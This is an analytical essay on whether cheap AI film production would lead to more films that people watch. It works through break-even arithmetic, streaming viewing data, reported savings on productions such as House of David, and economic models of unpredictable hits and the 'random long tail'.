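# Would cheap AI film production produce more films that people watch, or only more films?

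## The question, the terms and the state of the video market

Generative video models are AI systems that produce moving images from a written description, a still picture or existing footage. Film crews, effects houses and amateurs use them for shots that used to require a set, a location or weeks of animation. Some released films and serials are AI-made, meaning that a model generated nearly all the images. Others are AI-assisted, meaning that a crew shot them with cameras and used the tools for some shots or tasks. The tools can lower the cost of making both kinds of film, but people who work with them disagree about whether they also lead to more films that people watch.

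Cristóbal Valenzuela, who co-founded and runs the video-generation company Runway, put the hopeful view plainly in April 2026 when he said a studio could spend $100 million on 50 films instead of one. He called it "a quantity problem". In Semafor's *Runway CEO* (2023), he was already anticipating a new "golden era" of cinema. Another founder, Nikola Todorovic of the AI production tool Flow Studio, claims that the technology can cut production costs by 95% and let in new filmmakers, as Dean (2026) reported in *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*. Both men sell the tools, which is a reason to be careful with the 95% figure but not to dismiss the argument.

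Valenzuela's proposal to make fifty films for $100 million would give each film $2 million, and a studio could already make fifty films at that budget without AI. The proposal is interesting only if AI tools let a $2 million film look and play like one that now costs a good deal more.

The usual reply is that viewers have always been short of time rather than films. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in the creative industries, point out that attention is finite while the cost of production has collapsed. Woodbridge, whose studio of about fifty people uses the major AI platforms in its daily work, thinks that once almost anyone can execute an idea, taste and intent are what remain valuable. If he is right, a studio that makes 50 films is still competing for the same limited viewing time.

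### When a producer goes ahead

A producer pays to make a film once, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people watch it or a hundred million. Economists call this a fixed cost. Write F for the production cost, M for the cost of marketing and distribution, and R for the revenue that the producer expects. The film goes ahead if

R ≥ F + M

Suppose each viewer brings in r dollars on average. The film then needs an audience of at least

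N = (F + M) / r

With r at $5 (an invented figure, for the arithmetic only), a $100 million film needs 20 million viewers just to cover its production cost, and a $2 million film needs 400,000. Marketing changes the picture. If it takes another $2 million to bring the small film to people's notice, N rises to 800,000. Now let AI cut F by 95% and leave M alone. The total falls from $4 million to $2.1 million, and N falls to 420,000. So a 95% saving on production has lowered the bar by a bit less than half. The 50 films also need 50 marketing campaigns, and at $2 million apiece those would cost as much as the films did. (The single big film would have needed a large campaign too, of course.)

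High costs can end a series that people watch, as may have happened to Netflix's *The Boroughs*. It drew 23.1 million views in the first half of 2026, where a view is total hours watched divided by running time. That put it among the service's top 50 shows, but Netflix cancelled it after one season. TheWrap's *Netflix Viewership in 2026* presented the cancellation as a sign that expensive series have to clear a higher bar. If cost was the reason, the audience was too small for the budget, and a cheaper second season might well have gone ahead.

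At the other end of the scale, some works are never made. *Why Slop Matters* (2026), an essay on the low-grade AI content that critics call slop, defends extra supply on this ground. It concedes that the world has plenty of media, but argues that for any given person there is something they would happily watch that does not exist, because too few other people share their taste to cover its cost. In the symbols above, the potential audience for such a work is smaller than N. If F fell far enough, some of these works would become worth making.

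R is harder to determine than F. Most of the profit in film comes from a few hits, which do far better than the typical release. Whether 50 attempts are more likely to produce a hit than a single expensive one depends on how well producers can identify good projects beforehand. R is also hard to measure on subscription services because nobody buys a ticket. Hennig-Thurau, Ravid and Sorenson (2021), in *The Economics of Filmed Entertainment in the Digital Era*, observed that success has become harder to define now that a title can pay its way by attracting subscribers, keeping them, or helping to sell advertising. For example, according to TheWrap, live events account for about 1% of viewing on Netflix and about 5% of its content spending, but they produced six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years. The same film can also have quite different values of R in cinemas and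 on streaming services. Sony's animated film *Goat* disappointed in cinemas early in 2026 and then came 15th among films on Netflix.

Most of the disagreement arises because the inequality describes one film and holds the rest of the market fixed. If every studio makes 50 films instead of one, each producer's R also changes, because the producers compete for the same viewers.

### More works, more audiences, more value

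If F falls and other things stay equal, producers will make more works. Economists call the arrival of a new work or producer in a market "entry", and lower cost almost automatically increases it. More entry doesn't necessarily mean that more works find an audience or that viewers are better off.

Whether a work found an audience depends heavily on the threshold used. Netflix's first engagement report included every title that members had watched for more than 50,000 hours in six months. For a two-hour film, that equals 25,000 complete viewings worldwide. A film can pass that mark and still lose a lot of money. Earning back F + M is a much stricter test, and the threshold for a hit is higher still.

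Value to viewers is different from both. Economists measure it as consumer surplus, the value people get from what is on offer beyond what they pay for it. Suppose everyone in a town watches 20 films a year. The number of films on offer doubles, and people still watch 20, but five of those are now new ones. The new films' audience has come from other films and not from extra viewing, which is called business stealing. If people like the new five about as much as the five they dropped, nobody is much better off. If they like the new five much more, they are a good deal better off, even though they spend no more time watching. Total viewing hours are therefore a poor guide to value, and the number of titles is a worse one.

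*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Netflix experiment in which these quantities changed by different amounts. It followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it stood on the first day, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised hours watched by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. Members also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, for shorter ones) on the first day, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The average title they played was no better a match than before, and slightly worse on a couple of measures. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, suspect that the extra plays were of titles people would otherwise have skipped. The experiment changed what people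 saw on the home page, so it did not directly test the effect of making more films. It does show that people can spread nearly the same hours over more titles and find more that they like.

### Is there already too much to watch?

People replying to Valenzuela often assume that the market is full. The obvious evidence is the size of the catalogues. Netflix's *What We Watched* listed more than 18,000 titles above its 50,000-hour cut-off for the first half of 2023, and these made up 99% of viewing. Netflix lists each season of a series separately, so there are fewer distinct shows, but still more than any subscriber could watch.

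No subscriber wants the whole catalogue, so the fact that each one ignores most of it is weak evidence of oversupply. If one subscriber wants thirty titles and her neighbour wants a different thirty, a service has to carry all sixty to keep them both. Hennig-Thurau and colleagues describe streaming companies as building large libraries for roughly this reason, even though the companies know that many of the titles have limited appeal. Oversupply would have to mean that the last titles added cost more to make than they were worth to viewers.

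Television offers a rough test because its output has fallen sharply since 2022. The market research firm Ampere Analysis counts orders, which are decisions to make a series, scripted or not. Telecompaper's *US linear TV series orders more resilient than VoD* reported that, by this count, US streaming orders fell 41%, from 1,144 in 2022 to 678 in 2025. Orders for linear television, which consists of scheduled broadcast and cable channels, fell 26%, from 1,773 to 1,304. Combined orders fell by about a third. Scripted orders on linear channels, however, rose from 236 in 2023 to 262 in 2025. The slump seems to have stopped, but without a recovery. In December 2026 Ampere put the global television industry at a steady 25% below its 2022 peak, with Britain hit harder than the rest of Europe, according to C21Media's *UK hit especially hard by scripted commissions slump, Ampere’s Guy Bisson reveals*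 (2026).

In *פחות סדרות, כמעט אותה צפייה* (2026) ("Fewer series, almost the same viewing"), the Israeli news site Walla covered a report that the number of series and seasons released in the United States had fallen for a fourth year running, to little more than half its earlier level. According to the report, viewing held up and audiences leaned towards older shows.

This looks like good evidence for the sceptics, because if the market could lose nearly half of its new series without losing much viewing, the missing ones can't have been adding many hours. But companies presumably cut the projects they had least faith in, so we can't infer much from their loss about the value of an average new series. Viewers also had an enormous stock of older programmes to fall back on, and the data on hours can't rule out that they liked these somewhat less than the series that nobody made. The fall in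 orders also fits Valenzuela's argument reasonably well, since it suggests that many series of the 2022 kind could not cover their costs, which he expects to fall.

Older programmes are serious competition for new ones. Parrot Analytics' *Netflix is growing engagement but what generates economic value* estimates that library titles, as the firm defines them, made up about 51% of Netflix viewing in early 2023 and about 63% in the second quarter of 2026. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* reports that nearly half of the viewing of its original productions in that period went to titles from 2023 or earlier. New releases still do well at the very top, as five of the ten most-watched shows in the first half of 2026 had premiered within those six months.

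While commissioned series declined, cheaper kinds of video multiplied. TV Tech's *U.S. Streamers Triple Amount of Creator Led-Programming in One Year* (2026), again drawing on Ampere, found that US streaming services had tripled their programming by online creators in a year. More than three-quarters of it was on Fox's Tubi, so the increase mostly reflects one company's strategy and is not yet an industry-wide change.

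*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. The researchers recorded 3.3 million public videos on OpenAI's Sora feed over 54 days and followed a public counter on the site of the video company HeyGen for 90 days. Together, these observations imply at least about 133 million videos a year. The rest of the estimate comes from figures that other providers publish, with xAI's Grok Imagine alone accounting for about 3.8 billion videos. The estimate counts generated clips, including tests, failed attempts and private jokes. The number of finished works must be far smaller, and the number of films smaller still, so the total does not measure how much there is to watch.

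YouTube is the better example of cheap supply at scale, since anyone can upload to it. It has led Netflix in hours watched in the United States for years, and new data in July 2026 showed it was also ahead worldwide, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix says watch hours are quality over quantity* (2026). This suggests that audiences will watch inexpensive productions too. Some of these videos do well next to studio work. Collections of YouTube videos by Ms. Rachel, a children's presenter, had 69 million views on Netflix across two seasons in the first half of 2026, and the first season ranked ninth among all shows. But she is one of the most successful of a vast number of uploaders, so her success is weak evidence of how the next one will do.

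Total viewing on Netflix grew slowly over the past year, even as the company added video podcasts, creators' shows and live events. Members watched 95 billion hours in the first half of 2025, 96 billion in the second half, and more than 97 billion in the first half of 2026, a six-month record according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). TheWrap put the rise over the year at 2%. Series viewing rose 4.5% to more than 74 billion hours, while film viewing fell 3.1% to 23 billion. John Conca, an analyst at the research firm Third Bridge, saw no increase in hours per member from the new formats and concluded that they were unlikely to drive engagement. Netflix does not publish podcast viewing separately, but includes it in "Other Shows", a category with 757 million hours in total, so podcasts can't have taken more than about 0.8% of viewing. These figures are consistent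 with business stealing, but they are weak evidence for it because nobody knows what members would have watched without the additions.

Measured in hours, Netflix viewing is less concentrated on a few titles than one might think. Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* says that no title takes more than 1% of viewing, and the leader in that period, the second season of *Squid Game*, took 0.7%. No Film School's *97 Billion Hours* gives 454.3 million hours for the top series of early 2026, *His & Hers*, and 266.8 million for the top film, *War Machine*, or roughly 0.5% and 0.3% of the total. The record-holder, *KPop Demon Hunters*, had 482 million views in the second half of 2025, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2025* (2026). At a hundred minutes per view, that would be about 0.8% of viewing.

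Viewing on Netflix is spread very unevenly across titles. Carta's *Netflix Released Brilliant Data and Wrapped It in a Good Story* sorted the 18,000 titles of early 2023 by hours viewed. About 89% had fewer than 10 million hours, about 11% had between 10 and 99 million, and 0.5% had 100 million or more. That top group was only about 90 titles, but it must have had at least 9 billion hours, roughly a tenth of the total. The show rankings for early 2026 are similarly uneven. The leader had 104 million views, the top 50 began at about 21 million, and a broadcast of the Actor Awards with 2 million did not make the top 1,000. Two million is far below the leader's total, but about a thousand shows had at least that many views in half a year.

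Netflix's recommendations drive around 80% of viewing hours, so they have a large influence on how widely a title is watched. Aridor and colleagues explain that recommendations tend to favour titles that are already popular because the system learns who likes a title from the people who have watched it. When too few people have, it recommends something widely liked instead. Better algorithms reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the experiment, they moved plays from the top 5% of titles towards the next 45%, and the sum of each title's squared share of plays, a standard index of concentration, fell by 1.2%. The bottom half of the catalogue gained almost nothing because those titles still generated too little data for the improvements to help much. A new low-budget film has no viewing history, so it is likely to stay in that bottom half unless its producer spends on M to get it a first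 audience.

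## What film budgets show about where the savings fall

A production budget covers many separate expenses, and generative tools barely reduce some of them. How much AI can cut the cost of a film therefore depends on how its producers divide the money. The 95% saving that Todorovic promises treats F as a single sum.

### Where the money goes

Follows collected 107 film budgets for *How do film budgets change as they grow?* and sorted their costs under four headings. "Above the line" covers the writers, producers, director and top few actors. "Below the line" covers everyone and everything else involved in the filming, such as the camera crew, sets, lighting, costumes and locations. "Post-production" covers turning the raw footage into a finished film, and "other" includes costs like insurance, accounting and financing.

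Blockbusters have a median budget of about $200 million. *AI Use Cases in Hollywood* (Shapiro, 2023) estimates that 15–20% of such a budget goes above the line, about 50% below the line and 25–30% to post-production. These shares are rough and based partly on talks with a few producers. Visual effects make up most of the post-production cost. They cost about $50 million on an average film of this size and can approach $100 million on a superhero film. About two-thirds of the whole budget goes to labor. Smaller films can divide their budgets quite differently, and a drama set in two apartments, for example, has hardly any effects to save on.

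AI does little to reduce above-the-line pay. If the people above the line take 20% of the budget and keep their fees, a producer could cut F by 80% only by getting everything else for free, and couldn't cut it by 95% at all. Todorovic might fairly answer that new filmmakers don't hire expensive stars, but then part of the saving comes from doing without stars, which producers could do before AI.

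Netflix's *The Further Misadventures of Cliff Booth*, directed by David Fincher, is an extreme case. According to figures that World of Reel repeated from the newsletter Puck, Brad Pitt received $40 million to star, Fincher $20 million to direct and Quentin Tarantino $20 million for the script, out of a rumoured total of about $200 million. On those figures, the three fees make up 40% of the budget. According to a summary on the Russian site Film Pro, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said in December 2026 that AI had let Fincher do things, such as making actors look younger, that would have cost $40 million five years earlier or been impossible. Even if the AI work had cost nothing, it would have saved only half as much as the three fees.

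### How the tools cut the rest

A two-hour film has about 173,000 frames, and many effects jobs, such as removing an actor's wrinkles, require an artist to alter every frame in a shot, sometimes pixel by pixel. With newer tools, the artist corrects a few reference frames and the software applies the change to the others. People in the industry therefore expect the largest savings in this work. Studio executives interviewed for McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* (late 2025) expected efficiency gains of as much as 80–90% in visual effects and in making three-dimensional digital objects. If this optimistic forecast came true in full, an average blockbuster would save $40–45 million of its $50 million effects bill, or a little over a fifth of its total budget.

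Filming is the largest block of spending, and here the tools replace things that a crew would otherwise have to build, hire or travel to. In the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* (2026), the director Jon Erwin described how he did this on *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode series for Amazon. A crew of 100 shot the whole series in a week without leaving Los Angeles. Cardboard boxes stood in for the columns of Pharaoh's palace, and AI covered them with carvings. The set had room for 20 extras, which AI turned into hundreds. Erwin's team generated the water for the parting of the Red Sea in under an hour, a job that he said would normally take weeks. They showed it on a wall of LED screens so that the star, Ben Kingsley, had something to react to. Erwin did not use AI for Kingsley's acting, but he did use it to make him look younger.

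Most of the earlier gains came before filming, in tasks such as storyboarding, script breakdowns and shot planning. These tasks cost little compared with a shoot, but a crew that knows exactly which shots it needs spends fewer days on set and reshoots less.

A faster tool doesn't reduce costs in proportion. Mohsen Mousavi, an executive at Netflix's effects company Eyeline, told a conference in Turin that generative models can do 60–70% of the work on a shot, but that the last 30% is what matters in film (Film Pro, October 2026). Artists still have to do that last part, and if it is the slow part, the production will save much less than 60%.

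### Savings that productions have reported

In 2025 Sarandos said that generative AI had produced a collapsing building in the Argentine science fiction series *The Eternaut* ten times faster than traditional effects tools could have. IBC also quoted him as saying that the cost without AI would not have been feasible on the show's budget. In July 2026 he told investors that the documentary series *The American Experiment* contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, made in half the time and for half the money of other methods, according to Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*. If the five episodes run for about an hour each, those 17 minutes are around 6% of the series, so halving their cost may have changed the total very little.

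According to *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026), Sarandos also said that many productions would have left such shots out because they couldn't afford them. If a battle scene costs $100,000 by traditional methods and $50,000 with AI, a production that would have paid the $100,000 saves half of it, but one that would have skipped the scene spends an extra $50,000. That production gets a better-looking series, but its F goes up. Netflix's partners used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in the first half of 2026, mostly in post-production. At least some of those productions would otherwise have skipped the shots, so we can't count all 300 titles as cheaper.

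In April 2025, Sarandos made another comparison, between Martin Scorsese's *The Irishman* and *Pedro Páramo*. Rodrigo Prieto, the cinematographer on *The Irishman*, directed *Pedro Páramo* and used AI to make actors look younger. The Stack quoted Sarandos as saying that the film's entire budget was about what the effects on *The Irishman* had cost. But the two films may have needed very different amounts of de-aging, and some of the difference in cost may come from five years of ordinary progress in effects.

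The largest reported saving on a whole title comes from Erwin's earlier series for Amazon, *House of David*. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of its second season, said each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had assumed the show would need $12–15 million. That would be a cut of at least 58%. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI* reports that the season contained between 350 and 400 AI-generated images, up from about 70 in the first. Erwin told TheWrap that the cost of these shots was "minuscule" compared with traditional effects. Runway, which supplied some of the tools, claims they cut five months from post-production on the first season.

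These figures are a good reason to believe that AI has made this kind of series much cheaper. I am inclined to discount the 58% somewhat, though, because nobody ever spent the $12–15 million. That figure was an estimate for a more conventional production on the scale of *Game of Thrones*, and it isn't clear that Erwin would have made the series that way. He has declined to disclose the budget of either series.

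### What the tools add to the bill

In McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm*, a 2026 interview with two of the firm's consultants, Jamie Vickers put the price of an AI tool subscription in the low double digits of dollars a month. A professional production needs much more than one subscription. The second season of *House of David* used 30 tools, some of them traditional. Erwin's team also tried 18 versions of the parting sea. A producer pays for the rejected versions too, both in computing and in the hours people spend reviewing them.

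Rights are a less predictable expense. Deloitte's predictions for 2025 warned that a studio using a public model might be liable for infringement if the training data included protected works. The studio also might not fully own footage that a model mostly generated, because US copyright law requires enough human authorship. The producer Lori McCreary told McKinsey that she now has to document where humans contributed to a script to show that it qualifies for copyright. A studio can avoid some of these problems by training a model on its own films, but Deloitte warned that such a model might need updating within six months.

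AI vendors will also want a share of the savings. The patent for the AI tools of InterPositive, the company Ben Affleck sold to Netflix in March 2026, describes how AI providers could earn substantial revenue by charging a fraction of what their customers save.

None of these additions looks large enough to wipe out the savings on an effects-heavy film, but they might on a small drama with few effects.

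### What consultants and vendors forecast

The patent also contains the most detailed public forecast of savings by budget line. Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* (2026), drawing on reporting by Deadline, lists projected cuts of about 50% in visual effects, 70% in background actors and stand-ins, 40% in set dressing, 40% in additional filming units and 30% in the art department. On a hypothetical $32.1 million of below-the-line costs, which here include effects, the cuts save $7 million, or 22%. If the people above the line account for 15–20% of the film's total budget, the saving on the whole film is 17–19%.

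Affleck filed the patent application in November 2024, when he had a product to develop and reason to make the savings look large. The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means* pointed out that he has since moved from talking about cost to talking about creators. Companies in this business have an incentive to play up savings to investors and play them down to crews, so it helps to know who a figure was meant for. Moneywise overstated the savings by applying a 20% cut to all of Netflix's content spending of about $18 billion, which gave more than $3.5 billion a year. That spending also includes star and writer pay, live events and licensed programmes, which the patent's savings don't cover.

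McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, from early 2026, has the estimates by stage, based on interviews with more than 20 people in the industry. They reported potential for productivity gains of 5–10% in specific uses that year, mostly in development and pre-production, where early adopters were already seeing gains of around 5%. In post-production they were using AI for dubbing, for sorting footage and for searching video libraries, and expected more later. Physical production, which McKinsey calls the majority of production activity, lagged behind because of the limits of the tools, the protections in actors' contracts and worries about how audiences would react. Several executives thought that AI output was not yet good enough for premium productions. (The Amazon and Netflix titles suggest that this judgement is already out of date for crowds, battles and landscapes.)

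The firm forecasts that in 2030 some form of AI could play a part in work that accounts for about $10 billion of US spending on original content, roughly 20% of the total. The $10 billion is the cost of that work, not the expected saving. If AI halved the cost of all of it, total spending would fall by 10%. Vickers thinks the studios that adapt best will be able to make equivalent content with around 30% less effort.

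Forecast savings for ordinary productions run from about 10% to 30%, while reported savings on effects-heavy ones reach about 60%. I don't think these figures conflict, because a conventional film still has to pay for its stars, its crew and most of its shooting days, whereas a biblical epic would have spent most of its money on the things AI replaces.

### What an 80% cut does to the total

Suppose, generously, that a producer does get 80% off F. Before the cut the film cost F + M. Afterwards it costs 0.2F + M, so the total has fallen by

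0.8 × F / (F + M)

The second factor is the share of total spending that went on production before any savings. Shapiro notes that marketing a film can easily cost as much as making it, or more. Marich's *Marketing Often Exceeds Film Costs* (2024) found the same pattern in Deadline's annual rankings of film profitability. It also occurs with very low-budget films. Follows's *What it costs to self-distribute and promote an independent film* describes *Sriracha*, a 2013 documentary that cost Griffin Hammond $12,728 to make and $27,807 to market and distribute. The first two films below are invented and the third is Hammond's.

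| Film | F | M | Total before | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little marketing | $10m | $1m | $11m | $3m | 73% |
| Marketing equals production cost | $10m | $10m | $20m | $12m | 40% |
| *Sriracha* | $12,728 | $27,807 | $40,535 | $30,353 | 25% |

The audience a film needs to break even falls by the same percentages if revenue per viewer stays the same. A film that a streaming service promotes mainly on its own home page is probably closer to the first row, while a film in cinemas is closer to the second. With a more realistic saving of 20% on production, the film in the second row would cost only 10% less overall.

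AI can cut parts of M as well. One studio executive told McKinsey that marketing material was an "obvious and lower-stakes use case", and it shouldn't be hard to make trailers and posters more cheaply. But a large part of a campaign's cost is buying advertising space, and a cheaper trailer doesn't reduce that cost.

### Was money what stopped the unmade films?

If cost limits the number of films, there must be projects that producers want to make and would make if F were lower. Nobody keeps a full public count of finished scripts that producers option (pay for the right to buy later) but that never reach the screen. Studios seldom publish their reasons for turning a project down. The remaining evidence is individual cases, which are suggestive at best.

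There seem to be good unfilmed scripts at any given time. The Black List, an annual survey of film executives' favorite unproduced scripts, has run since 2005, and it included *The King's Speech*, *Argo* and *Spotlight* before they won the Academy Award for best picture. But *The King's Speech* and *Spotlight* consist mostly of people talking in rooms. Cheaper crowd scenes and explosions would have helped either film very little, and both were still made within a few years of being listed.

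A project can also stall for reasons other than money. According to Shapiro, a director and actors usually agree to take part first, then somebody finances the film, and only then does serious spending begin. Getting that far can take years. A star can be busy or uninterested. Leonardo DiCaprio, for example, reportedly turned down $3 million for a small part in *Cliff Booth*. There are also few buyers, with seven accounting for 84% of US spending on content, according to McKinsey. A writer whose script has become cheaper to film still has to persuade one of them that people will want to see it, or find the money and the audience some other way.

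AI can help with some of these obstacles. Erwin wrote *Moses* in January 2026 and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI, and Amazon approved the series the same month. Speed probably mattered as much as cost, because Kingsley had only a short gap before his next job and Erwin says a production of this kind would previously have needed six months of preparation.

*House of David* is the best evidence that cost keeps ideas from being produced. When Erwin first pitched it, studio executives told him to come up with something smaller. The first season reached 44 million viewers worldwide, according to the Miami Herald, and the second cost far less than studios had assumed such a show would need. Erwin says *Moses* "would have never been made otherwise". Vickers says more generally that in 2026 studios approved shows that probably would not have happened without AI and that the effect is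 visible in some companies' accounts, but he doesn't name the shows.

These cases are hard to interpret because "too expensive" depends on the audience the executive expects. In the symbols of the previous section, an executive who rejects a series at $12 million an episode is judging that R is less than F + M, and either a lower F or a higher R would change the answer. Amazon approved *Moses* after *House of David* had shown that many people would watch a biblical epic, so it had better evidence on R as well as a lower F. The first season of *House of David*, which drew those viewers, used only about 70 AI shots.

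Offering the same script to the same buyers at different prices would separate the two explanations. Cost was the obstacle if they refused it at $50 million but took it at $15 million with the same cast, and it wasn't if they still refused it at $2 million. Nobody has run that experiment, but we will see a rough version of it as F falls. If cost was the main obstacle, the extra films should mostly be of kinds that used to be expensive, such as epics, science fiction and animation, and a fair number of them should earn back F + M. (Sarandos says AI can cut the time needed for an animated feature from five years to two.) If studios were instead mainly short of projects they expected people to watch, scripts that were always cheap to film would still be rejected about as often as before, and buyers with lower costs would order roughly as many titles as they do now. Producers with cheap tools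 would start to run out of good stories, as some makers of AI micro-dramas in China already report.

In July 2026, Netflix's Ted Sarandos said that the savings from AI would probably go into more content. *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher's 'Cliff Booth' Possible* (Bryant, 2026) reports that by December he was stressing quality instead, telling investors that "there's a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones. Netflix expects its content spending to rise by about 10% in 2026. If it is using AI savings to make more titles, the number of its new productions should start to grow faster than its budget.

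## Economic theory: why more attempts can yield more good films

Suppose AI makes films cheaper and studios spend part of the saving on making more of them. The economic case that this would produce more good films starts from evidence that studios mostly can't tell in advance which films people will like. If they could, the extra films would be weaker ones that they had narrowly rejected at the old cost, and viewers wouldn't gain much.

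### Which films a fall in cost adds

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, worked out the argument for recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 as costs fell. Write T for everything a producer must spend to bring out a work, which is F + M in the earlier notation, and y for the revenue that the work will really earn. The producer doesn't know y and has only a forecast,

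y′ = y + ν

where ν is the forecasting error. The producer goes ahead if y′ is greater than T.

If ν is always zero, a fall in T from $10 million to $2 million (invented figures again) adds exactly the films that will earn between $2 million and $10 million. None of them will out-earn any film that producers were already making.

If producers make forecasting errors, the fall in cost adds the films that they expect to earn between $2 million and $10 million, but a film with a forecast of $4 million might take $300,000 or $90 million. Most of the added films will disappoint, but a few will be among the best-liked of the year, and nobody would have made them at the old cost. If forecasts were worthless, the added films would be as good on average as the existing ones, because both would be random selections.

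Aguiar and Waldfogel call the gain from such misjudged works the random long tail. The ordinary long tail is the older idea that an online shop can stock obscure titles that a physical shop has no room for. A bookshop with room for 100,000 titles will stock the ones that sell best, so the next 900,000 that an online shop carries are mostly books that few people want. The extra titles are worth having, but many of their buyers would have found something nearly as good in the bookshop. The random long tail consists of works that would not have been made at the old cost, and some of them are popular enough that a bookshop would display them prominently.

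Aguiar and Waldfogel compared two hypothetical ways of removing two-thirds of the new songs of 2011 in the United States. Removing the songs with the lowest sales forecasts reduced consumer surplus by nearly 20 times as much as removing the songs that sold worst. The ratio hardly changed when they varied how readily listeners switch from one song to another, but it depends heavily on how well labels can forecast sales.

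How well companies can forecast a work's success also affects how many more works they release when costs fall. In their model, the cost of bringing out a song had to fall by a factor of about 100 to triple the number of new songs. If labels had no ability to forecast, a fall of about 10% would have been enough, because every song would look equally promising and a small saving would make many more songs worth releasing at once. Unless film producers forecast much worse than record labels, savings of 10–30% on ordinary productions should add some films but not come close to tripling the number.

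### How much producers can predict

Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, treats unpredictability as a basic property of creative work. Nobody knows what buyers will pay for a film until the producer has spent the whole budget and shown them the finished film. The slogan for this, "nobody knows anything", comes from the screenwriter William Goldman. Caves still considers forecasting worthwhile, because a single hit is worth so much that even a slight improvement in picking projects covers the salaries of many executives.

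In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (1999), De Vany and Walls tested the slogan on 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. The average film took $17 million in American and Canadian cinemas (in 1982–84 dollars), but the median film took only $6.9 million, because a few blockbusters pulled the average up. A film had to do better than 78% of the others to earn back its production budget from its cinema run. That estimate assumes that the studio keeps half the ticket money. It leaves out marketing costs, which would raise the 78% figure, and foreign and video sales, which would lower it.

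Above $40 million, revenues followed a Pareto distribution. The share of those films that also passed some higher figure x, in millions, was roughly

(40 / x)^1.91

About 27% of the films that earned over $40 million passed $80 million, and about 7% passed $160 million. Such high revenues are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution, which adult heights follow. Walls (2005) reports that the upper tail of film revenues is heavier even than that of a log-normal distribution, which is already skewed towards high values. Measuring twice as many people barely raises the height of the tallest, but releasing twice as many films from the same Pareto distribution raises the typical top film's revenue by about 44% (2 to the power 1/1.91), provided there are enough viewers.

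A lopsided distribution doesn't by itself prove that success is unpredictable, though. Incomes are lopsided too, but anyone can guess that a surgeon earns more than a cleaner. De Vany and Walls have more direct evidence that success is hard to predict. An equation with stars, sequels, genre, rating and year explained only 12% of the variation in profit. But a producer who has read the script has information that the equation leaves out, so the 12% probably understates how well producers can predict profit.

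Aguiar and Waldfogel dealt with the same problem in music by adding the record label to their forecasts, reasoning that better labels sign more promising artists. This raised the share of the variation in songs' appeal that they could explain from 24% to 41%. The share dropped to 32% when they forecast 2011 from 2010 data, as a label would have to. "Nobody knows" therefore seems to mean that professionals can predict some of the outcome, but not most of it.

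### How the average can fall while the 100th-best film improves

AI may also raise or lower the typical quality of films. A skilled director might make better films, or more films of the same standard, while people who could never have made a film before start making bad ones. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, explain how viewers or readers are affected when both the number of works and their typical quality change. They describe quality with a normal distribution, which is simpler than the Pareto distribution but adequate here.

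A film's percentile is the percentage of releases it is better than, and its rank is its position counting down from the best. If the number of releases doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the distribution of quality stays the same, the 90th-percentile film is as good as before, but it is now the 200th-best film instead of the 100th, so the new 100th-best film is better than the old one. Rank is much closer to what matters to a viewer, because she watches a certain number of films rather than a percentage of the catalogue.

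The table illustrates their three cases with invented numbers. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 throughout and an average of 0 before the change.

| Case | Works | Average | 90th percentile | 100th best | Single best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| More works, same quality | 2,000 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Same number, worse | 1,000 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
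| Many more works, lower average | 5,000 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Reimers and Waldfogel think the last case is probably the most relevant to AI, and they illustrate it with the same fivefold increase. The average film in that row is clearly worse than before, and so is the film at the 90th percentile. A critic who sampled releases at random would be right to complain. But the 100th-best film is better, while the single best is about as good as it was. (In their data on books, the top 100 new titles a month in each category did not improve after language models arrived, but the next thousand did.)

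More attempts improve the top 100 only if the increase in numbers is large enough to make up for the fall in average quality. With an average of −0.5 and only 2,000 works, the 100th-best would score about 1.1, which is lower than before.

### What the extra choice is worth

To go from quality to value, economists often use the logit model, in which each person picks the option he likes best and tastes differ at random. Let δ be a work's appeal, meaning the satisfaction that it gives an average person compared with doing something else. Doing something else has an appeal of zero. The value of the whole choice to each person is then proportional to

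log(1 + sum of e^δ)

where the log is the natural logarithm, the sum runs over all the works on offer, and the 1 stands for doing something else.

With 1,000 works that each have δ = −7, the sum is 1,000 × e^−7 = 0.912 and the value is log(1.912) = 0.648. About 48% of people choose one of the works, and the rest do something else. Adding 1,000 equally good works doubles the sum to 1.824 and raises the value by about 60%, to 1.038. If the added works have δ = −10 instead, the sum rises only to 0.957, and the value rises by less than 4%, to 0.672.

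Suppose instead that ten of those 1,000 weak works turn out to have δ = −3, so that each is about 55 times as popular as an ordinary work. The average appeal of the added works is still about −9.9, but the value now rises by 39%, almost entirely because of those ten. This is a small example of the random long tail, and it shows why the average appeal of new works is a poor guide to whether adding them was worthwhile.

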